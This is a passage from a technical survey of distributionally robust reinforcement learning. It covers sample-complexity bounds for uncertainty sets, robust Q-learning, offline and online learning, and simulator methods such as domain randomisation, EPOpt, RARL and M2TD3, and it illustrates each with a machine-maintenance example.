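Shi and colleagues' total-variation bound is never larger than the ordinary one, and is smaller when σ exceeds 1/H. They also prove a matching lower bound, so the saving is real. It arises because the adversary makes the states more alike in value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values. From any state, the adversary can send a fraction σ of the probability to the worst state, so

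max V ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ) max V + σ min V].

Subtracting min V, which is at least zero, from both sides gives R ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)R, so R ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, robust values differ by at most 9.2, while ordinary values can differ by 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities matter less when the next states have similar values. The number of samples needed for each state-action pair grows like H²R/ε², which is H³/ε² when R = H and H²/(σε²) when R is about 1/σ.

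This comparison uses the same absolute error ε for both problems, but an error of 1 matters more when values differ by 9 than when they differ by 100. If the learner wants an error of at most 1% of the possible range, then by the same formulas the robust problem needs about ten times as many samples as the ordinary one. Total-variation robustness therefore saves samples only if the required accuracy is an absolute amount.

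Chi-square sets can be harder to learn because of the square root in their dual. If a breakdown has a small nominal probability p₀, the adversary can raise it to about p₀ + √(σp₀). With N samples, the estimate of p₀ has an error of about √(p₀/N), which is small for rare breakdowns. The square root multiplies this error by about ½√(σ/p₀), giving ½√(σ/N) however rare the breakdown is. If a breakdown lowers the return by about H, and the error recurs over H steps, the total error is around H²√(σ/N). Reducing it below ε takes about σH⁴/ε² samples. In the ordinary problem, breakdowns can each lower the return by about H only if p₀ is at most about 1/H, so the same calculation gives H³/ε².

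The effect appears even in the machine example, where a chi-square radius of 0.0278 raises p from 0.1 to 0.15, as does a total-variation radius of 0.05. After 100 simulated runs, the owner has a 7% chance of wrongly deciding to service the machine with the chi-square set and a 4% chance with the total-variation set. The chi-square set also widens when the sample happens to contain too many breakdowns.

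Shi and colleagues' lower bound confirms that chi-square learning needs H⁴SA/ε² samples when the radius σ is near 1, H times as many as an ordinary MDP requires. When σ exceeds about H³, the requirement grows in proportion to σ.

### The current bounds for Kullback-Leibler sets

The factor of exp(H) in early KL bounds is about 22,000 for γ = 0.9 and more than 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Later work replaced it with 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites H⁴SA/(p_min ε²) as the best earlier bound and reduces it to roughly H³(H + 1/p_min)SA/ε² for a radius near 1. Its bound equals the ordinary one when the radius is below both 1/H² and p_min.

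At a radius of log(1/p_min) or more, the adversary can make even the rarest possible outcome certain. The learner then only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. About SA/p_min samples are enough to see each transition at least once, regardless of ε. For the machine, log(1/p_min) is the radius of 2.3 found earlier, and the owner needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakdown.

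The table compares the bounds for H = 100 and ε = 1.

| Set | Samples per state-action pair | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary problem) | H³/ε² | 10⁶ |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | H²/(σε²) | 10⁵ |
| Chi-square, σ = 1 | H⁴/ε² | 10⁸ |
| KL, radius 1, p_min = 0.001 | H³(H + 1/p_min)/ε² | 10⁹ |

The first three rows have matching lower bounds. For the KL row, Wang and colleagues' lower bound is about 10⁸. According to the same paper, sets defined by other L_p distances have the same sample complexity as sets defined by total variation.

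### Robust Q-learning, update by update

The methods above estimate a kernel and then plan with it. Q-learning instead keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and adjusts it after every transition. It is easy to make robust for contamination sets, in which the adversary picks the next state with probability ρ and the nominal row applies otherwise. After a transition from s to s' with reward r, the learner computes the target

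r + γ[(1 − ρ) V(s') + ρ min V], where V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a),

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards it. The sampled next state represents the nominal part of the row, and the worst state in the current table represents the adversary's part.

For the machine, let ρ be 2/9 for a run and zero for the other actions, so the worst breakdown probability is 7/9 × 0.1 + 2/9 = 0.3. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

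| Update | Transition | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run, still working | 1 | Q(Working, run) = 0.50 |
| 2 | service, still working | 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.20 | Q(Working, service) = 0.60 |
| 3 | run, breaks | 1 | Q(Working, run) = 0.75 |
| 4 | repair succeeds | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 | Q(Broken, repair) = 0.34 |
| 5 | run, still working | 1 + 0.9 × (7/9 × 0.75 + 2/9 × 0.34) = 1.59 | Q(Working, run) = 1.17 |

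Ordinary Q-learning would have used a target of 1.68 in the last update. The robust target is lower even though the run succeeded, because it includes the possibility that the adversary breaks the machine. At the final values of 7.5 and 6.14, the target is 7.48 after a successful run and 6.52 after a breakdown. Their average under the nominal p of 0.1 is 7.38, the worst-case value of running. The updates therefore match robust value iteration on average. They converge if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its adjustments suitably over time.

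This works with one sample at a time because the worst-case value under contamination is linear in the nominal row. For KL sets, the worst-case value contains the logarithm of an average, and a single sample gives a biased estimate of that logarithm. Wang and colleagues report that methods that don't estimate the kernel generally need more samples for KL sets than methods that do.

The cited bound for contamination sets is H⁵SA/ε², but a simpler method can do better if ρ is the same for every state and action. The term γρ min V then adds the same constant to every reward, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The learner can therefore find the optimal robust policy by solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − ρ). After allowing for the effect of errors on min V, this takes about H²R/ε² samples per state-action pair, with the same R = 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) as for total variation.

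### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often the learner has only a log of past decisions and can't request more data. If every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction μ of the log, Shi and colleagues' bounds still hold with SA replaced by 1/μ. Few logs meet this condition, because people rarely record many examples of actions they consider bad.

Partial coverage is a weaker requirement, under which the log needs enough data only about the states and actions that the best robust policy would encounter. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) measures this by dividing the best robust policy's visit frequency for each state-action pair, capped at 1/S, by the pair's frequency in the data. It then takes the largest ratio over all pairs and all kernels in the uncertainty set.

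Ordinary offline learning needs the comparison only under the nominal kernel. Suppose the log comes from an owner who always ran the machine, with p = 0.1. The machine was broken about 17% of the time, but at p = 0.3 it would be broken 37.5% of the time. The ratio for repairs is therefore 2.25, so the log must be correspondingly longer to give the same information about repairs. A log from an owner who always serviced the machine would still support a plan to keep servicing it.

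With partial coverage, a rarely tried action may look good by luck. Offline methods therefore subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a larger penalty for actions with less data. This statistical pessimism protects against errors in estimating the process that produced the data, so it fades as data accumulate. It differs from robustness to a changed environment, which protects against differences between that process and the one the policy will face. No amount of data from the first process can remove those differences. The confidence sets of Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, protect only against estimation error.

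The table shows both adjustments for logs in which 10% of runs end in a breakdown. The pessimistic limit uses Hoeffding's inequality at the 95% level, and the robust limit uses a total-variation radius of 0.05.

| Runs in the log | Worst p, pessimism only | Worst p, robustness only | Worst p, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 (service) | 0.15 (run) | 0.27 (service) |
| 1,000 | 0.14 (run) | 0.15 (run) | 0.19 (run) |
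| 100,000 | 0.10 (run) | 0.15 (run) | 0.15 (run) |

If the radius were 0.12 instead, the owner would service the machine no matter how long the log was. The two allowances can be added because total variation satisfies the triangle inequality. KL divergence does not, so a planner who uses it can't simply add the two radii.

For total-variation sets and partial coverage, Blanchet and colleagues (2023) give a bound of C·H⁴S²A/ε², where C is a coverage ratio. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) include this bound in a comparison in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*.

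### Learning online, and states that never occur in training

Lu and colleagues study a learner that can act in the training environment but can't reset it to an arbitrary state. Regret here is the total gap, over K episodes, between the robust value of the best policy and that of the policies the learner used. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap per episode goes to zero.

Lu and colleagues prove that, for some problems with total-variation sets, any algorithm's regret is at least of order σHK, although a learner that could query a simulator would solve them efficiently. They attribute this to support shift, where the worst-case kernel can reach states that never occur in training.

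Suppose the machine never breaks in training, but p can be as high as 0.1 after deployment. Servicing isn't available, and there are two repair methods, one that works half the time and one that never works. An owner who knows the right method guarantees 8.59. An owner who doesn't know can toss a coin before each repair, which guarantees 7.83. More training doesn't reduce the gap of 0.76, because the machine never breaks in training and the owner never gets to try a repair. With a queryable simulator, the owner could start in Broken and test both methods.

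Learning becomes possible again if the lowest robust value is known to be zero, a condition that Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value. In the total-variation dual, min V is the only term that nominal samples can't estimate, and the condition sets it to zero. The learner also doesn't need to know how to act in the worst state, since no action there can guarantee a positive return. The condition would hold if a breakdown destroyed the machine permanently. Earlier work assumed such a "fail state", which is a special case of the condition. The condition doesn't hold for the repairable machine, because the value of Broken is 82% of the value of Working.

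Under this condition, Lu and colleagues' algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the nominal kernel from all the episodes so far.
2. Compute robust values for the estimate, adding a bonus to each state-action pair that shrinks as data about it accumulate.
3. Follow the policy that looks best under these values for one episode.
4. Add the new transitions to the data.

The bonus makes the online learner try actions it has little data on. An offline learner instead subtracts a penalty for sampling error, but both guard against the worst kernel. The online algorithm's regret grows like √K, and it needs about H² min{H, 1/σ}SA/ε² episodes. A larger radius σ reduces the number of episodes needed, as it does with a simulator.

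Another way to avoid support shift is to choose a set that can't add new transitions. Lu and colleagues extend their result to sets like Osogami's, which limit each probability to a fixed multiple of its nominal value. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) claim bounds of H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² steps for chi-square sets and H⁵ exp(2H²)SA/(p_min ε²) steps for KL sets, without further assumptions. Here p_min covers only the transitions that the best robust policy can encounter. The KL bound is too large to be useful in practice, since exp(2H²) is about 10⁸⁷ for ten-step episodes. As shown earlier, sets that can't add new transitions give no protection against breakdowns that never occur in training.

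States that are rare in training can still make a robust policy hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) relates this difficulty to a "supremal visitation ratio", which compares how often the process visits a state under the kernels in the uncertainty set and under the nominal kernel. Online learning is feasible if this ratio is moderate, and hard examples show that some such condition is necessary.

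Suppose, for example, that an episode of 100 steps starts with up to 60 fair coin tosses. The first tail leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step, while 60 heads in a row lead to a room with two buttons, one with a reward of 0.5 per press and the other with none. A chi-square radius of 1 lets the adversary make every toss come up heads, so the guarantee depends on knowing which button gives the reward. In training, the learner reaches the room about once in 10¹⁸ episodes, but Ghosh and colleagues' chi-square formula requires only about 10¹¹ training steps for an accuracy of 5. The formula therefore can't hold for this chain unless it leaves out very large constants or lower-order terms, and their claim to need no further assumptions is doubtful.

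### Large state spaces and average reward

All these bounds grow with the number of states S, so they are of little use when the state is a camera image, for example. Function approximation replaces the table of values with a formula. In the linear case, the value is a weighted sum of d known features, and the aim is a bound that depends on d instead of S. Much of the theory uses "d-rectangular" sets, which apply the factor models described earlier to these features. Lu and colleagues list offline and online algorithms published in 2024 for such sets, including an online one that assumes a fail state. They also list a 2025 extension to more general formulas.

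Most of these methods learn values first and derive the policy from them. In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) adjust the policy directly, as practical reinforcement learning often does. They penalise departures from a reference policy, which keeps the updates tractable. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and that the policy's suboptimality is polynomially bounded, matching the performance of value-based methods.

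With a total-variation set, the discounted bounds can also be used for long-run average reward. They go to infinity as γ approaches one, but the range R stays below about 1/σ. A policy whose discounted robust value is within e of the best has an average reward within (e + R)/H of the best guaranteed average. The learner can therefore solve a discounted problem with H proportional to 1/(σε) and e about 1/√σ. Shi and colleagues' bound then gives about 1/(σε)² samples per state-action pair, or 10⁶ for σ = 0.1 and an average-reward error of 0.01. The argument fails as σ approaches zero, because R is then no longer bounded and the average may depend on rare events that determine where the process ends up.

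## Robust training with neural networks and simulators

The state of a robot or vehicle consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, so a planner cannot keep a table with one value per state. A common test problem is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward without falling. Its state has 11 numbers and its action has three joint torques. Dividing each of these 14 numbers into only ten levels would give 10¹¹ states and 10¹⁴ state-action pairs, and every sweep of robust value iteration would solve an inner problem for each pair.

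Physics simulators also make robust training harder because they return one next state for one setting of their parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, rather than the probabilities of all the next states. A robot's torso mass affects the transitions in every state, so when the mass is unknown, the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Evaluating even one policy over such a set is NP-hard in general. In H-infinity control, engineers have long treated similar problems as games between a controller and a disturbance. These games give strong guarantees, but *Taming the Adversary* (2026) calls them intractable beyond low-dimensional systems.

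Researchers therefore replace the table with neural networks, functions with thousands of adjustable weights. One network, the policy, maps a state to an action. A second network, the critic, is often added to estimate the value of taking an action in a state. A training program runs the policy in the simulator and adjusts the weights in the direction that seems to raise the return. This works in high dimensions, but it loses two guarantees of the exact theory. Training can stop at a policy that is only locally best, and the size of the critic's errors is unknown, so the value it gives a policy is only an estimate.

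### An average over models or a minimum

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to prepare a policy for a wrong simulator, and it has no adversary:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter from its range.
3. Run the policy without telling it the values, and update it as in ordinary training.

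Write J(π, ω) for the expected return of policy π when the parameters are ω, and Ω for the set of possible values. With uniform draws, domain randomisation solves

max over π of [ average over ω in Ω of J(π, ω) ],

while a robust MDP solves

max over π of [ min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω) ].

Domain randomisation and robust planning can favour different policies even in the machine example. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.3, always running the machine is worth 8.59 at one end of the range and 6.71 at the other, with an average of 7.57. Always servicing it is worth 7.5 across the whole range. Domain randomisation therefore favours running, which has the higher average, while robust planning favours servicing, which has the better worst case.

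The right objective depends on what the range means. If a factory has hundreds of machines whose breakdown probabilities really are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, running them all earns more in total. If the owner has one machine and uses the range only because he doesn't know its breakdown probability, the even spread is an assumption without evidence, and it determines the plan. As the range widens upward from 0.1, the robust planner switches to servicing when the upper end reaches 0.204, while domain randomisation switches only when it exceeds about 0.32. Domain randomisation guarantees nothing for any single kernel in the range, even though the range looks like an uncertainty set.

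### Training on the worst simulated models

A method from Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, lies between the average and the minimum. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a few hundred models (240 in their experiments) from a probability distribution over the parameters.
2. Run the policy once in each model and record the return.
3. Keep only the worst fraction ε of the runs.
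4. Update the policy to do better on those.

Setting ε to 1 gives domain randomisation, and lowering it puts more weight on bad models. In the machine example, running the machine has an average return of 7.47 over the worst 90% of the range, so an owner with ε = 0.9 already chooses to service it.

Averaging over the worst fraction ε is the same as facing an adversary that can reweight the models but, as with Osogami's set, can't multiply any model's probability by more than 1/ε. This adversary is weaker than the one in a robust MDP, and training against it gives no guarantee for individual models, because a policy can fail on a few of them if it does well enough on the rest of the worst fraction. The algorithm also ranks single runs instead of models. A lucky run at p = 0.3 can have a higher return than an unlucky one at p = 0.1, so training partly guards against bad luck under a good model.

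Rajeswaran and colleagues used ordinary training to produce Hopper policies, each with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9. Each policy became unstable when the mass was even slightly different. In a larger test, they varied torso mass (from 3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping (1 to 4) and joint inertia (0.5 to 1.5). They drew training models from bell-shaped distributions over these ranges and tested the finished policies on a grid of parameter values.

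| Training models | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean parameters only | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All sampled models (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes simply from training on many models. Concentrating on the worst tenth of them then doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by only 5%. It improves the 5th percentile much less, leaving it at about half the mean, so a minority of models still cause large losses. Reducing ε to 0.05 barely improves the 5th percentile and lowers the mean further.

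Using a small ε from the start also makes learning unstable, because discarding the good runs leaves the policy with little information about what success looks like. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

### An opponent that applies forces

Listing every parameter that might be wrong is hopeless for a complicated robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating all modelling errors as extra forces instead. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Their method, usually called RARL, trains a second network to apply such forces:

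1. Hold the opponent fixed and train the policy for several updates to increase the return.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the opponent to reduce the return.
3. Repeat both steps until the policies settle.

At every time step, both networks receive the state, and the simulator applies the policy's torques and the opponent's force together. Each permitted force leads to a different next state, so the force limit defines a set of transition kernels and is the radius of that set. The set is s-rectangular because the opponent chooses its force separately in each state and doesn't receive the current action.

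A bounded force can't reproduce every modelling error. In the Hopper experiments in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the opponent pushes on the foot with up to 5 N. A torso that is 1 kg heavier presses down with an extra 9.8 N even when the robot stands still, so the uncertainty set doesn't include that robot. A higher force limit would cover more errors, but Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong opponent can always stop the robot from doing its task.

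In the exact theory, the game has a solution that neither side can improve on, but alternating training may not find it. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues show this in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) with a game in which each side chooses one number. Suppose the policy chooses x to maximise the return y² − x² + 3xy, and the opponent chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. The best x for a given y is 1.5y, and the most harmful y for a given x is −1.5x. If the two sides take turns making these choices, starting from y = 1, they move to x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.375 and so on, getting further from the solution each time. If both sides instead take small steps at the same time, they spiral in towards zero.

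RARL doesn't train either side to its exact best response, so it need not diverge like this. But the policy and the opponent each train against the other while the other keeps changing. *Taming the Adversary* reports that the opponent can converge faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. It regulates the opponent by changing the objective to use a ratio of cost to disturbance.

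Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in most of this research. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an opponent. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored higher on the two-legged HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and about the same on the other three tasks. They then changed the torso mass and the friction, which had kept their standard values in training. The RARL policies kept more of their return than the others did for most combinations of mass and friction. This supports the idea that training against an opponent's forces also helps when the simulator's parameters are wrong, though it doesn't establish a lower bound on the return.

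Later tests were less favourable. One way to test a trained policy is to freeze it and train a new opponent against it. In simulated driving, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that RARL policies earned about the same reward as ordinary ones under such an opponent. Training against several opponents may not fix this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) argues that averaging over all of them may reduce robustness, and one variant of its method did badly even against the worst opponent it had trained with. Because training a new opponent is an incomplete search for the worst kernel, the policy's return under that opponent is only an upper bound on its guaranteed return.

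### Searching the simulator's parameters

Tanabe and colleagues search for the worst parameters directly. They assume that the real system matches the simulator for some unknown ω in Ω, and that ω stays fixed during an episode. The uncertainty set is therefore exactly the family of transition kernels that the simulator produces for ω in Ω, and it keeps all the links between states that a shared mass or friction coefficient creates. One of their examples is a single controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly.

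Their method, M2TD3, gives the critic the parameters as an additional input, so that it estimates Q(s, a, ω). Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw ω at the start of each episode, at first from the whole of Ω and later mostly near the current candidates for the worst value.
2. Fit the critic to the stored transitions, each labelled with its ω.
3. Compare several candidate values of ω under the critic. Move the worst one in the direction that lowers the policy's estimated value, and move the policy in the direction that raises it there.
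4. Replace a candidate with a random one if it is too close to another or is rarely the worst.

The search takes little computation because the critic can test a new ω without new simulation. But the estimated value can have several local minima in ω, so the search can miss the true worst case, as it did for the boat. The critic also averages over states that the robot visited under all the sampled parameters, which may differ from the states it would visit under the worst ones. The resulting max-min policy is therefore approximate and has no certificate.

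In an experiment with an inverted pendulum of unknown pole mass, the worst-case return depended heavily on the search. It averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. Using five candidates without ever replacing those that were rarely the worst lowered the average to 541. The standard errors are around 100, so the difference between five and ten candidates may be chance.

The main comparison covered 19 tasks, each with one to three uncertain parameters, built from six MuJoCo environments. Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task, then tested each policy on a grid with ten values per parameter, running it 30 times at each grid point. They used the lowest average on the grid as their estimate of the worst case. Domain randomisation used the same underlying learning algorithm as M2TD3.

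| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two parameters | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Inverted pendulum, pole mass | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Hopper, one parameter | 621 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case in 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomisation had the better average in 13, though some of the differences are within the variation between training runs. The four-legged Ant shows the expected trade-off, with a better worst case for M2TD3 and a better average for domain randomisation. For HalfCheetah, M2TD3's average return was a third lower and its worst case was no better. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that such results occur because worst-case optimisation is generally less stable. Training for the average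 can therefore produce a better worst case than training for the worst case directly, if the latter is poorly optimised.

Even where M2TD3 performs best, its worst-case performance can be far below its average, as it is for the Hopper. The true worst case may be even lower, because it can lie between grid points. Such grids are also practical only for a few parameters.

The same experiments show that training against an adversary with too much freedom produces over-cautious policies. M3DDPG trains against the worst ω at every time step, although the tests keep ω fixed throughout an episode. A version of Tanabe and colleagues' method built on the same learning algorithm had a better worst-case return than M3DDPG in 17 of 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with one uncertain parameter, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130. The two-kernel example showed that a changing adversary lowers the guarantee,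 and in these experiments guarding against a changing adversary also lowered the return under fixed kernels.

They also adapted RARL so that its opponent chose the simulator's parameters instead of forces. In all 19 tasks, this version had a lower worst-case return than their own method with the same learning algorithm. For Ant with one uncertain parameter, even its average return was negative, so training had failed altogether rather than produced a cautious policy. These results are evidence about alternating training, but they don't directly test the original RARL, whose opponent applies forces.

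### Worst-case value targets

Neural networks can also be trained with the robust Bellman operator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) adds a worst case to the value updates of an existing algorithm for continuous control. The critic's target uses the least favourable transition model for each state and action separately, so the implied uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.

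Mankowitz and colleagues proved that their operator is a contraction, so repeated exact updates would converge. The proof doesn't bound the error that arises because a neural network fits the targets only approximately. Mankowitz and colleagues also proposed a less conservative "soft-robust" objective. Policies trained with either the robust or the soft-robust objective did better than ordinary ones in nine MuJoCo domains with perturbed dynamics.

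The program needs a short list of models so that it can take a minimum over them at every update. Tanabe and colleagues point out that the choice of models then affects the worst-case return. For example, if the list for the machine stops at p = 0.2, the owner runs the machine even when the true p is 0.3.

Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues published in 2022, does not require a list of alternative transition models. It uses the total-variation dual from the previous section, so it needs only samples from the nominal kernel. However, its uncertainty set is less realistic because it includes transitions that no change in mass or friction would cause, such as a robot in mid-stride suddenly lying on the ground.

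RAMBO learns a simulator from a fixed dataset and uses it as the adversary. As Chen and colleagues describe it, training adjusts the model to lower the value of the policy's transitions, while a likelihood term keeps the model close to the data. This resembles Wiesemann's likelihood regions, but a penalty replaces the fixed boundary, so the set of models has no stated confidence level. The adversary's strength depends on a weight that has to be tuned. Chen and colleagues list this weight as zero for Walker2d, so the model there is not trained adversarially.

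### What recent benchmarks measure

Until recently, most researchers tested each method on its own tasks and perturbations, which made the methods hard to compare. *RRLS* (2024), the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, provides six MuJoCo tasks with predefined uncertainty sets and four baseline methods. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks and disruptions. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both as new and not yet widely used.

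Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the methods in this section, testing 14 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones in 220 altered environments. All but eight of these environments change the simulator's physics. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they scaled gravity, body shape and motor strength up or down by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Other tasks changed friction, wind or engine power. They trained each algorithm five times, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per condition. Scores are normalised so that, on most tasks, a random policy gets 0 and a strong reference policy gets 100.

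The robust algorithms did better on average at every level of change. From the mildest level to the most severe, the scores of both groups fell and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation combined with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, performed best under changed dynamics. Among those that learn from a fixed dataset, methods that learn a model of the dynamics and train on its predictions performed best.

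These results are good evidence that randomisation is a strong baseline, but they don't show that it has the best worst case. The scores are averages over perturbations, and domain randomisation maximises such an average. The RARL versions also used different base algorithms, so the scores reflect the quality of the underlying learner as well as robustness. Two robust algorithms trained for about five million steps, while an ordinary baseline trained for two million, so longer training may explain part of the lead.

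Most of the tests also lie outside the sets the methods trained on. For the three walking and hopping robots, domain randomisation drew parameters within 10% of their nominal values, so only the mildest tests fall within its range. A robust MDP gives no guarantee outside its uncertainty set either. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well the policies extrapolate, which matters in practice, rather than how well each method solves its own max-min problem.

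A policy with high average performance can also fail at something the reward doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and tested it with friction, mass, damping or delay outside the training range. Plain domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, as did SPiDR, a method that also penalises actions whose outcomes differ widely between the randomised models. But the plain randomisation policy exceeded a limit on joint strain in every episode, while the SPiDR policy stayed within it in 84%. Only SPiDR was trained with this limit as a constraint, so a fairer conclusion is that widening the range of models doesn't replace a missing constraint.

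### From the simulator to the real system

A guarantee over simulated kernels applies to a real robot only if some setting of the simulator reproduces that robot exactly or closely. Tanabe and colleagues assume that such a setting exists. Their framework covers wear that changes the robot slowly enough to ignore within one episode, but not effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable.

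Rajeswaran and colleagues tested whether a policy could handle a model error it had not been trained on. They fixed the Hopper's torso mass at 6 in every training model and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still worked for a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the training models varied the mass too. So training on some errors gives partial protection against others. How far this extends to real hardware is uncertain, because the "real" robot in the test was another simulation with one parameter changed.

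Measurements can show whether a range is wide enough. Chen and colleagues used logs from a real two-armed robot to measure an execution delay of 83 milliseconds, which matches the second of the four levels in their simulated tests. Without such a measurement, nobody can tell whether a policy that works at the third level can tolerate more delay than the real robot has.

Data from the target system can also be used to update the set of models used in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues started with a distribution over torso mass and friction that was far from the target's true values. After each episode on the target, their program sampled parameter settings, weighted them by how well they matched the observed transitions, fitted a new distribution and retrained the policy on it. The Hopper could move forward without falling after five episodes and had a good policy after 11. They estimate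 that ordinary training on the target alone would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. The target was again simulated. The sampling requires much more computation as the number of parameters grows, and it works poorly if the initial distribution gives the true values a very low probability, because few samples then fall near them.

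## Why perturbed transitions are a different threat from perturbed observations or rewards

The robust policies described so far guard against a transition kernel that differs from the nominal one. They still assume that the agent sees the true state, that the machine carries out the chosen action, and that the planner knows the rewards. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the nominal kernel is exactly right.

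*Robust Gymnasium* divides a single step of the agent's loop into stages and lets a disturbance enter at each one.

| Stage | Disturbance | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | False observation | The gauge shows Working when the machine is broken |
| What it does | Altered action | The owner presses "run", but a repair starts |
| Where it lands | Changed kernel | A run breaks the machine with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1 |
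| What it is paid | Different true reward | A run earns 0.85 instead of 1 |
| What it learns from | Corrupted reward signal | The books show 0.85 for a run that earned 1 |

Each disturbance can be random noise or chosen by an adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies robust learning methods by what is perturbed and how adversarial the perturbation is.

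### A false view of an unchanged world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model false observations as a state-adversarial MDP. In each state s, an adversary picks a false state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s), such as all the positions within a GPS receiver's error. The policy chooses its action as if the state were ν(s), but the world moves on from s. The probability of reaching s' is therefore

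P_ν(s' | s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) P(s' | s, a).

The weights π(a | ν(s)) are non-negative and sum to one, and the rows P(· | s, a) are the nominal rows for the true state s. So whatever observation ν(s) the adversary shows the agent, the next-state distribution is a mixture of the distributions that the agent's actions produce in s. An adversary that perturbs the kernel changes the rows, so it can produce next-state distributions that are not mixtures of the nominal ones.

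Suppose that repairing a working machine, or running or servicing a broken one, earns nothing and leaves the machine's state unchanged. With p = 0.1, a working machine then breaks with probability 0.1 after a run and never after a service or repair. A false gauge can therefore only produce breakdown probabilities between 0 and 0.1, while worn bearings can produce 0.3.

The narrower range does not make false observations less harmful. The table gives guaranteed returns from a working machine.

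| Policy | True gauge, p up to 0.3 | p = 0.1, gauge can miss breakdowns | p = 0.1, gauge can always be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run if the gauge shows Working, otherwise repair | 6.71 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Service if the gauge shows Working, otherwise repair | 7.50 | 7.50 | 0 |
| Service whatever the gauge shows | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

The policy in the second row, which is the robust-MDP solution, withstands missed breakdowns only because a serviced machine never breaks. If the gauge always shows Broken, the owner repairs a working machine forever and earns nothing. The robust MDP does not account for this failure, because its adversary can send the process to a bad state but the planner always sees that state correctly and can respond. The figure of 82% for the value of a broken machine relative to a working one therefore holds only if the owner notices the breakdown.

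Protection against false observations provides little assurance against changes in the transitions, such as those caused by worn bearings. The two kinds of robustness are easy to confuse because the literature uses the same name for both. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to the worst-case transition kernel.

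### No policy may be best in every state

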